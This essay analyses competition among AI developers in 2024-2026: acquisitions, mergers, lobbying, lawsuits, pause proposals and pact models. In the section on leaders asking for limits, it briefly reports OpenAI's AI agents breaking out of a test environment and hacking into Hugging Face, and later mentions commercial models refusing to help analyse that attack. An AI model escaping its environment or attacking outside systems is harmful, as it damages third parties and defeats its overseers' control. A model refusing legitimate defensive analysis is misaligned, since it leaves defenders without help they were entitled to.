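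Adept said that continuing to build its own general models would have meant spending a lot of its time raising money. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion less than a year before its deal, so even a large investment had not delayed the deal for long.

*Two Ways to Die, One Way to Live* argues that buyers chose this arrangement to avoid merger review. In the United States, a company that buys another company or its assets worth more than $119.5 million (the 2024 threshold) must usually notify the government and wait, typically 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information. Hiring people doesn't normally require notice, and neither does a non-exclusive license, which lets the seller license the same technology to others. An exclusive license can count as buying an asset, so buyers have a reason to accept a non-exclusive one.

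A long merger review can be very damaging in a fast-moving industry. Amazon spent 17 months trying to buy iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, and gave up in January 2024 after European regulators objected. Over 17 months, an AI start-up's models would lose nearly all their commercial value, and many of its staff would probably leave.

The license also lets the researchers keep using what they built without a dispute over trade secrets, and the fee gives the start-up's investors some of their money back. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, most of it for the license. The buyer avoids taking on products it doesn't want and most of the start-up's legal liabilities.

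Regulators can still examine such deals. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger under British law. It cleared the deal because Inflection had put little competitive pressure on Microsoft. Microsoft might therefore have got permission to buy Inflection outright, but it would have had to wait for a decision it couldn't be sure of.

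### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, merged with xAI in February 2026. Building xAI's data centers had been very expensive, and SpaceX had an established business that could help pay for more. Cross Entropy gives the merged company's value as $1.25 trillion.

By late March, after the merger, nine of xAI's eleven co-founders had left, and Musk said xAI "was not built right first time around". The company hired a researcher from Mistral and product engineers from Cursor, a start-up whose AI assistant helps programmers write code. Despite the departures, Grok 4.6 was close to the leading models in August, so xAI had evidently caught up, at least for a while.

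SpaceX then bought the rest of Cursor. It had announced in April that it could either acquire the company or pay $10 billion to work with it, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). In June, days after going public, SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion in stock. The deal closed only two months later, on August 14, so an ordinary purchase can sometimes be quick enough for the AI industry. Regulators probably had less reason to object than if Google had bought another chatbot company, because SpaceX and Cursor mostly sold different things.

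Each side had something the other lacked. xAI had few business customers, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026), while Cursor was popular with professional programmers. Cursor, which relied partly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, got access to SpaceX's chips. It expected to build more powerful models with them, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* (2026).

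### Sovereign AI and the Cohere merger

Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha are merging and specializing in sovereign AI, meaning systems that a government or company can run under its own country's laws, with its data kept in that country. South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates are among the countries trying to develop alternatives to American and Chinese technology, according to Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026).

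Customers who rule out American suppliers may accept a weaker model, because they have excluded the strongest ones. The American export order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gave such customers a practical reason to worry about relying on American suppliers. Mistral raised €3 billion in September to pursue these customers.

Cohere already had a second niche in banks and other businesses with strict data rules. Its revenue reached $240 million in 2025, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic earned 70 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Aleph Alpha had once looked like a German rival to OpenAI but, according to a news report reposted by Infinity Compliance, had given up large models for specialized business software.

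Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan to combine in April 2026 and signed an agreement on September 16. The combined company will keep the Cohere name, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Both companies call the deal a merger, but a source told BetaKit that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026). Cohere's shareholders were reportedly due to receive about 90% of the combined company. As of September, the deal still needed regulators' approval.

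The richer partner in this deal is a third company, Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and was already an Aleph Alpha shareholder. It promised €500 million. The new company will offer its models on Schwarz's cloud service, STACKIT, which could bring customers to Schwarz's data centers.

Investors seem to expect a lot from sovereign AI. Cohere was worth $7 billion in September 2025, and the reported value of the combined company is $20 billion. The Schwarz Digits announcement, *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), cites a McKinsey projection that sovereign AI could account for nearly $600 billion of a trillion-dollar annual market. Companies selling sovereign AI benefit from a high estimate. They also compete with free models, because a German ministry can download an American or Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Cohere and Mistral therefore have to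 sell support, security and trust as well as the model.

### Whether an exit calms the race

An exit leaves one fewer company trying to reach the frontier. In models of patent races, the leader may slow down once its only rival has gone. But AI has several serious developers, and the companies that leave are mostly far behind. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, how much safety the leader gives up depends on the gap between the two strongest competitors, and AI21's departure did not change the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

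An exit can also strengthen a company that is still competing to build frontier models. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google in 2021 and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. After the 2024 deal, he became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, Google's frontier model. Google was then trying to catch OpenAI, and by late 2026 it was close behind, though nobody can say how much Shazeer contributed to that progress.

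The staff who left Inflection also went back to building models. The deal ended Inflection's attempt to reach the frontier but helped Microsoft, a much richer company, start its own. Microsoft had until then relied mainly on OpenAI for its most capable models. It put Suleyman in charge of a new division, Microsoft AI, which released its own language model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. The model was trained on about 15,000 Nvidia chips.

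Cursor's programmers and customers also went to a company trying to overtake Anthropic and OpenAI, but this time the computing power moved in the other direction. SpaceX gave Cursor's team far more of it than Cursor had on its own. Cursor had not been a frontier developer, so its sale did not remove a competitor from the race and may have strengthened xAI.

AI21 is a better example of an exit that reduces competition. Its remaining researchers are working on Maestro, and no rival took over the team. The 110 people who lost their jobs may have joined other AI companies, but they would have gone separately and without a license to AI21's technology. A team that moves together can resume its work much sooner. GlobalFoundries' engineers also stopped competing at the frontier when they moved to older processes, although the company's customers took their orders to TSMC and Samsung.

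A merger can bring a specialized company back toward the frontier. Aleph Alpha had stopped building large models, but the April announcement included a promise to speed up work on "next-generation frontier models". Aleph Alpha's co-founder Samuel Weinbach said yes when asked in September whether the combined company could rival OpenAI and Anthropic. That looks very ambitious given Cohere's 2025 revenue of $240 million, and the company may end up serving its niche. But Aleph Alpha's researchers now have more money and a reason to try building frontier models.

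Licensing has a weaker effect. Apple's payments of $1 billion a year help Google but are small compared with the cost of frontier AI. Google may benefit more because Apple, one of the few companies rich enough to build a frontier model alone, has less need to do so.

Observers can also easily declare an exit too soon. In March 2026 Cross Entropy wrote that the number of companies building frontier models had fallen from five to three in six weeks, counting Meta and xAI as gone. Both released much stronger models within the next five months, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still ahead of the others in October.

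## Lobbying and litigation

A new law or court order can narrow or widen the gap between two developers even if neither trains a better model. Leaders and trailing developers therefore both have reasons to pay for lobbyists and lawyers. Economists have mostly studied how leading firms use lobbying and lawsuits to raise weaker firms' costs.

### How a firm gains from its rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that increasing competitors' costs is often a better strategy than undercutting their prices. A firm that sells at a loss to drive out a rival gives up profit now in the hope of earning more later, whereas a firm that raises a rival's costs can gain at once, even if the rival survives, because a rival with higher costs will usually sell less. The methods include exclusive contracts, advertising races and government regulation. Salop and Scheffman pointed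 out that a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. Suppose a rule raises the small firms' cost of producing one more unit by ΔMC, and the dominant firm's average cost by ΔAC. The dominant firm gains, even without changing its output, if

ΔMC / (1 + ε/(η(1 − σ))) > ΔAC.

The left side is the rise in the market price. σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and η measures how strongly the small firms' output responds to price. If σ is 0.5, ε is 0.5 and η is 1, the price rises by half of the small firms' extra cost. A rule that costs small firms $2 a unit then lets the dominant firm charge $1 more, so it profits if its own costs rise by less than $1 a unit. If customers cut their purchases more strongly (ε = 2),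 the price rises by only $0.40.

Many AI rules instead impose a fixed cost. Writing a safety framework costs about the same for a developer with a thousand customers as for one with a million. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory dealt with costs that vary with output. A fixed cost doesn't make the next unit more expensive, so it helps a leader mainly by causing some rivals to leave the market or never enter it.

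Suppose a law costs every developer $12 million a year.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Cost of the law as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its rate for the third quarter of 2026 | $67 billion | 0.02% |
| Cohere, in 2025 | $240 million | 5% |
| A small start-up | $40 million | 30% |

The law might drive out the start-up. If the leader then won a third of the start-up's sales and kept half of that as profit, it would gain about $6.7 million a year, less than the law costs it. Driving out two such start-ups would cover the cost. Driving out Cohere would be worth $40 million, but Cohere could probably afford to stay. A law that imposes a fixed cost therefore benefits a leader only if it drives out many small rivals or a few fairly large ones.

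### What each side should want

These incentives suggest which rules each kind of developer would support if it cared only about its own profits.

| Proposed rule | Leader | Trailing developer |
|---|---|---|
| The same fixed cost for everyone | can live with it | opposes it, unless it is rich |
| Exemptions for small firms or open weights | opposes them | supports them |
| Freedom to release weights and distill rivals' models | opposes it | supports it |
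| A right to use the leader's systems | opposes it | supports it |
| Limits on only the most capable models | opposes them | supports them |

The exception for rich companies matters because Meta was trailing in the third quarter of 2026 but had nearly four times Anthropic's revenue. It could pay for compliance at least as easily as a leader.

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties unless the developer earns money from them. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats such an exemption as a way for developers to avoid a cost by making their models open enough. In the paper's analysis, developers with weaker models often choose to be at least partly open even without regulation, so an exemption for openness would mostly benefit developers that are behind.

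### Mistral and Aleph Alpha in Brussels

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed obligations for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Mistral, then two months old, and Aleph Alpha wanted the AI Act to regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves. In a statement quoted by Willison (2023), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared a model to the programming language C and argued that governments ban malicious software, not the language people write it in. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the two companies feared that too much regulation would disadvantage them against American and Chinese competitors.

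Both companies had unusually good access to governments. Mistral had 22 employees, but its main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). On November 18, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing a code of conduct for these models instead of binding rules, as Agence Europe reported in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

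Negotiators reached a compromise in December. They dropped most of the Parliament's obligations and kept transparency rules, with heavier duties for models trained with compute above a set threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that only GPT-4 was then above the threshold. Mensch called the final law "perfectly manageable for us".

Mistral and Aleph Alpha had asked for a law with no rules for models, which would have exempted OpenAI too, even though a trailing developer should want a threshold that catches only the leader. The leaders didn't behave as predicted either. The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft traveled to Europe to lobby, and TIME reported that large American companies had tried to weaken the law throughout its development. A leader that could easily pay for compliance may still prefer no rule at all, especially if it can't predict how regulators will apply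 one.

It is hard to tell how much the start-ups' lobbying changed the result. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and its case relies heavily on who met whom. *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) also gives the two companies as the likely reason for the French and German position, but both governments wanted a domestic AI industry anyway. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green members of the Parliament asked whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The investment doesn't prove that it had, because Mistral had enough reason of its own to oppose the rules.

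### Musk's call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't quickly agree to pause. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month, and few other developers were close to matching it.

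Elon Musk signed the letter. A state filing shows he had founded X.AI Corporation on March 9, 13 days before the letter's date, but the public learned of it only in April, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* (2023). During the six-month pause, the new company could still have hired staff, bought chips and trained any model up to GPT-4's level. Its first model, Grok-1, came out that November and was weaker than GPT-4, so xAI could have followed the letter without changing its plans.

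Musk's concern about AI could have been sincere even though he had an interest in slowing OpenAI. He testified in 2026 that he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The judge in that case remarked that he was nevertheless building a company in the same field. Emad Mostaque, who ran the trailing developer Stability AI, also signed the letter, but so did Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and many other academics who had no competing product. Musk's signature is weak evidence about the danger because he also had a competitive reason to sign. The academics' signatures are better evidence that informed people were worried.

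### Musk's lawsuits

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He sued the company in 2024, arguing that it had broken a commitment to remain a nonprofit. He sought $150 billion for a charitable trust and an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The money would not have gone to xAI, but a forced reorganization could have made it much harder for OpenAI to raise capital. According to PBS, OpenAI argued that Musk was trying to undercut its growth and help xAI.

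On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, an advisory jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal because the jury had never ruled on the merits, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026). No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI broke a promise. Goldman quotes a Fortune journalist who had long assumed that, for Musk, "the lawsuit itself was the whole point".

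xAI also accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the case on June 15 because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take anything. OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. That is a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If a lawsuit slows a leader down, it does so mainly by taking up executives' time and worrying investors. Goldman thought the May verdict could clear the way for OpenAI to sell shares to the public.

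In a third case, xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in 2025, claiming that the integration of ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out competing chatbots. The suit roughly fits the prediction that a trailing developer will seek access, though xAI wanted access to the leader's customers. xAI settled with Apple in September 2026, and AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that the judge refused to let OpenAI see the terms.

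### How Microsoft's rivals used the law

Netscape had more success against Microsoft. In 1996, while it was losing browser users to Internet Explorer, its lawyers gave the US Justice Department a complaint of more than 200 pages. Sun Microsystems and Oracle, which also competed with Microsoft, joined the campaign. The department and 20 states sued Microsoft in May 1998, and Netscape's chief executive, Jim Barksdale, was the government's first witness.

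Microsoft said its competitors were using the government to win a contest they were losing in the market. The competitors plainly did hope to benefit, but prosecutors also had Microsoft's contracts and internal emails, which judges could examine without relying on Netscape's word. In June 2001 a federal appeals court unanimously held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by restricting how computer makers could promote other browsers. Microsoft had itself raised a rival's costs by making it harder for Netscape to reach users.

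The court rejected part of the government's case, the claim that Microsoft had tried to monopolize the browser market, and overturned an order to break up the company. Microsoft paid Netscape's owner, AOL, $750 million in a 2003 settlement, too late to help the browser. A settlement that late would probably be even less useful to a trailing AI developer, because its models go out of date much faster than a browser does.

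Rivals have won similar cases in other industries. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes a 1983 case in which a court held AT&T liable for raising the costs of companies entering the long-distance telephone market, including MCI, which brought the complaint.

### The open-weights letter

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 started a new argument in Washington about open weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (July 22, 2026) reported that the two leading developers were both skeptical of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

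Two days later, 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Reflection, published a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which contains the letter, admits that developers lose control of weights once they release them. It also defends distillation, which helps developers that have a stronger model to copy.

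On the first day, the split between companies that had signed and those that hadn't was almost exactly what the theory predicts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hadn't signed, and Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, described them as the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, but Anthropic still hadn't by August 3, when Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, Cohere, AI21 and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

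Rank therefore explains the trailing developers' support but not the split between Anthropic and OpenAI, which were close competitors for the lead. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggested looking at how each company makes money. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sell chips or cloud services whichever developer leads, and Amazon signed despite its investment in Anthropic. Google and OpenAI each release some smaller open-weight models, while Anthropic sells only closed ones. Companies could also sign the letter without committing to release anything.

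Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Quartz (2026), and supported mandatory safety tests for all capable models, open or closed. He also wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, as Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development*.

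Anthropic would benefit from both policies. It already pays for extensive testing, and less distillation would make it harder for others to catch up. A test that applies equally to everyone could be harder on open-weight developers because they can't correct a dangerous model after people have downloaded it, which is also a good safety reason to test such a model more carefully. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restrictions might favor large AI companies.

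### When leaders ask for limits

Some leaders have asked for limits on the most capable models, which a purely selfish leader should resist. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

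More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta wanted the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, though they didn't ask for an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026). They were particularly worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They also wrote that competition prevented any company from slowing down alone.

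Whether a slowdown would hurt the leader depends on how the slowdown is designed. Suppose a trailing developer is four months behind. If governments stopped all progress beyond today's frontier, the trailing developer could catch up in four months. If they instead halved every developer's speed, it would need eight months to reach the leader's current level, and the leader would still be advancing. A leader could therefore support the second policy for selfish reasons. The signatories didn't specify a design, so it is unclear from their request which kind they would accept.

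The request was also unlikely to succeed soon. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. A company risks little by calling for a policy that the government has ruled out. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who said technology companies often pay lobbyists to oppose what they support in public. He said OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Lobbying against a bill that might pass is better evidence of what a company wants than a general statement about the future.

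Some employees have made sacrifices for their views, which makes a cynical explanation less plausible for them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. That is an awkward thing for a senior researcher to say shortly before his company sells shares to the public. OpenAI paused some of its model training after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI lost time in a close race by pausing, though it also clearly needed to fix its security.

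### Telling motive from merit

A company can support a policy because it is profitable and still be right about it. Netscape, for example, wanted to hurt Microsoft, and Microsoft had broken the law. The prospect of profit is still a reason to check a company's factual claims, especially those that outsiders can't verify.

Salop and Scheffman suggested three tests for conduct that excludes competitors: whether the dominant firm profits, whether its rivals suffer, and whether consumers are worse off. A safety rule could meet the first two and still be good for the public. Similarly, Liebeler explains that a company that sues over such conduct in American courts usually has to show harm to competition in the market, not just to itself. Even the consumer-harm test is too narrow for AI, because a rule that prevents a catastrophe also protects people who never buy a model.

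The best evidence about motive comes from positions that change when a company's interests do, or that go against those interests. As a minister in 2022, Cédric O said that "we need more regulation". The following year, while lobbying for Mistral, he helped start an open letter against the AI Act. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, so he might have changed his mind for other reasons, but the switch matches his new job. Stronger evidence of sincerity would be a leading developer supporting strict rules that exempted its smaller rivals, or a trailing developer supporting a pause that also stopped its own next model.

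Evidence about the merit of these arguments has to come from the technology. The open-weights letter said open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic replied that the opposite was at least as likely in biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly while a defense takes years. Before a release, researchers could test part of this by measuring how much more a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks, and defend against them, than the tools they already have.

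Both sides can cite the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own models carried it out, so keeping their weights private didn't prevent the harm. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it used open models instead. But OpenAI restricted access to the unreleased model involved, which would have been impossible if the weights had already been public.

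## Stopping on purpose

A developer that thinks AI is advancing too fast can stop its own work without waiting for a law. Whether this makes anyone safer depends largely on what its rivals do.

### Giving up or holding back

AI21 and Adept stopped building general models because they couldn't afford to keep up. A developer might also stop because it believes the race endangers everyone. The two motives can be told apart by what would make the developer start again. A company that stopped because it couldn't win should return if it finds more money or a better method, while one that stopped because of the danger should stay out until the danger falls, even if it could win.

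A company's reason for stopping should also affect what it does with its staff and technology. A company that leaves for commercial reasons will sell to the highest bidder, which may be a rival that is still racing. A company that leaves because it fears the race has a reason to refuse that sale, unless it trusts the buyer to be more careful than the others.

In practice the motives overlap, because a developer gives up the least by stopping when it has little chance of winning. For the same reason, a trailing developer may be the easiest to persuade to stop.

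### The argument for pausing from behind

An online forum post, *Pause from behind losing heroically*, describes a hypothetical race between two developers to build superintelligent AI. The winner either gains control of the world or loses control of its AI, which kills everyone. The longer the winner pauses for safety work, the less likely this disaster is. A developer that is going to lose should prefer to lose to a careful leader, so it should stop and prove to the leader that it has stopped.

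The argument has four premises about the laggard:

- It can't overtake the leader if both keep going at their current speeds.
- The leader won't slow down enough by itself to let the laggard pass.
- The laggard would rather live under the leader than risk an AI takeover.
- Second place is worth nothing, because whoever finishes first controls everything.

The leader can then pause too without giving up its lead, as long as it would notice if the laggard started again and would still win if both resumed. It also has to be true that no new method will appear during the pause that would let the laggard catch up.

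Stopping can be worthwhile for the laggard even if the leader probably won't pause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the leader pauses in response, and that a pause would cut the risk of takeover from 20% to 10%. Stopping then reduces the risk by 3 percentage points on average. Under the four premises, the laggard loses nothing by stopping, so stopping makes sense even if it thinks the risk is small.

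In May 2026 the post's author wrote that they mostly no longer agreed with it. They thought AI might advance too abruptly for the race to unfold this way, and that a short pause probably wouldn't be enough to make superintelligent AI safe.

### When the laggard still has a chance

The payoffs in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues show how much the argument depends on the laggard having no chance at all. A safe win is worth 1 to the laggard, a safe win by the leader is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0. Let d be the chance of disaster if the race continues and q the laggard's chance of winning it. If a disaster is equally likely whoever wins, the laggard should stop only if this reduces the risk of disaster by more than

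(1 − d) × q × e / (1 − e).

If q is zero, any reduction is enough, as the post argues. The table shows the reduction needed when d is 20%.

| Laggard's chance of winning | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 5% | 1 point | 4 points | 16 points |
| 10% | 2 points | 8 points | impossible |

In the last case, the risk would have to fall by 32 points, but it starts at only 20. Even a modest chance of winning can therefore outweigh the benefit of stopping. The post acknowledges that, with some luck, a laggard close behind the leader might catch up.

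A developer far behind has less to lose by stopping, but its stopping also helps the leader less. For example, if OpenAI were still level with Anthropic, Anthropic couldn't safely slow down just because Moonshot had stopped. The post acknowledges that in a race with more than two developers, all except the leader would have to stop.

Distrust of the leader raises e. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic. If a laggard thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, e is 1 and the laggard never stops.

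Several developers earn money in the AI market of 2026, so the premise that second place is worthless doesn't hold there. It would become true only if one developer's AI gave it lasting control over the others. If AI improves gradually and defense is easier than attack, even a second-rate superintelligence could be very valuable, and a developer that had fallen behind would have a reason to keep going.

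The leader might also waste the time gained by a pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it would expect to slow or halt its own work for a while if its closest competitors did the same and it could verify this. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and wrote that "we must make wise use of the time we gain" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). These statements make it more likely that Anthropic would respond to a pause. But *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader in that position could spend the extra months on new products. The laggard could then start again, but it would be further behind than before.

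Trying to make the premises true can also backfire. A leader could race harder to convince the laggard that it has no chance, but that leaves less time for safety work. Restricting the laggard's access to chips would have a similar effect without speeding up the leader. The post recommended pausing while behind only if the race had already become desperate.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

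For the promise to apply:

- another project would have to be close to AGI, and closer than OpenAI
- OpenAI would have to consider that project safety-conscious and believe that it shared OpenAI's values
- the two would have to agree on terms, which the Charter leaves to be settled case by case.

The Charter doesn't appoint anyone outside OpenAI to decide whether these conditions hold. Anthropic was the most obvious candidate to meet them in late 2026, since it had the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index and a model at the frontier. But OpenAI was close enough to argue that Anthropic wasn't going to build AGI first.

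OpenAI's promise is to stop competing and also help the leader, which goes further than pausing while behind. The leader could use that help to reach AGI sooner, or use its larger lead to be more careful.

In 2023, while OpenAI was ahead, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. By April 2026, when Sam Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, Anthropic had become a major rival. The new document doesn't mention the clause. It says OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a joint delay, but it isn't a promise to stop competing.

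Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That is probably too strong, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June with the clause intact. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but the April document gives no reason for leaving the clause out. It does promise to resist power being concentrated in a few hands, which would be hard to reconcile with helping a single project reach AGI first.

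In September Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down. He said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also told Fortune that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Both remarks concern companies slowing down together. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly whether any rival meets the Charter's conditions.

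### Paying the laggard in knowledge

A laggard may be more willing to stop if it gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models such a bargain between two states. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy safely and checks that they aren't building weapons.

In each period of the model, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a useful discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. One discovery will be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage, but neither state knows in advance which discovery it will be.

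Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap stays the same. If the laggard does any research or the leader fails to share, the pact ends and the race resumes.

In one of the paper's examples, research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Learning something the leader already knows is worth 0.45 per period to the laggard from then on, or about 8.6 in total after discounting. A period of research is therefore worth about 3.4 to the laggard and costs it 1.25, including expected losses from accidents, so it would do research even with no hope of reaching transformative AI first. The pact gives it discoveries at the same average rate for free, but in return the laggard gives up its chance of winning.

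Under the pact, the leader is certain to win and avoids the accidents the laggard would have caused. It could gain about 8.6 by keeping one discovery to itself, but it would then have to race. How much having to race worries the leader depends on how close the laggard is.

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prefers to race | would share | race |
| 2 | accepts the pact | shares | no race |
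| 3 or more | would accept | prefers not to share | race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect because the laggard must be close enough to threaten the leader but not so close that it would rather try to win. It occurs when discoveries are frequent enough, each one is moderately valuable and unlikely to be transformative AI, and the stakes of winning are high. High stakes help because they make the leader more afraid of being overtaken. If losing the race means a loss of 1 per period instead of 4, the leader in this example refuses to share, however large or small the gap.

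If ordinary discoveries are worth much less, a state that is far enough behind drops out without a pact. If they are worth too much, the states always race, however large or small the gap between them.

Paying a laggard cash to stop research can fail where sharing knowledge with it works. A laggard that takes the money and does no research falls further behind, until it is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps it close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal.

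Neither side needs to be able to check everything the other does. The pact can survive even if the laggard can do research in secret, as long as transformative AI is far off or accidents would do serious harm. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can instead share a discovery on a fixed schedule.

The paper's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Security guarantees also helped keep that number low, however, and some studies have found that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons.

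### What would carry over to companies

The basic exchange could work between companies. Google already shares technology with Apple, though Apple hasn't promised not to build its own frontier model. But an AI leader has less to offer than the leader in the theoretical model, because a trailing developer can learn a lot from published research, open weights and distillation. The leader would have to share something its rivals couldn't easily copy, such as unpublished training methods.

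The model also has only two players. If Anthropic made a pact with Google, OpenAI could keep racing, and so could any researchers who left Google because it had stopped. A pact among all the leading developers would be more useful but harder to arrange, since a gap that suited one laggard might not suit another.

Unlike states, companies can normally rely on a court to enforce their contracts, which in theory should make cash payments more workable. But a contract in which a leader pays a rival not to compete would probably be illegal.

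### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but condemn agreements between competitors to limit output regardless of the reasons for them. A court might treat an agreement to stop developing models the same way. Safety may not be a defense, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding endangered the public.

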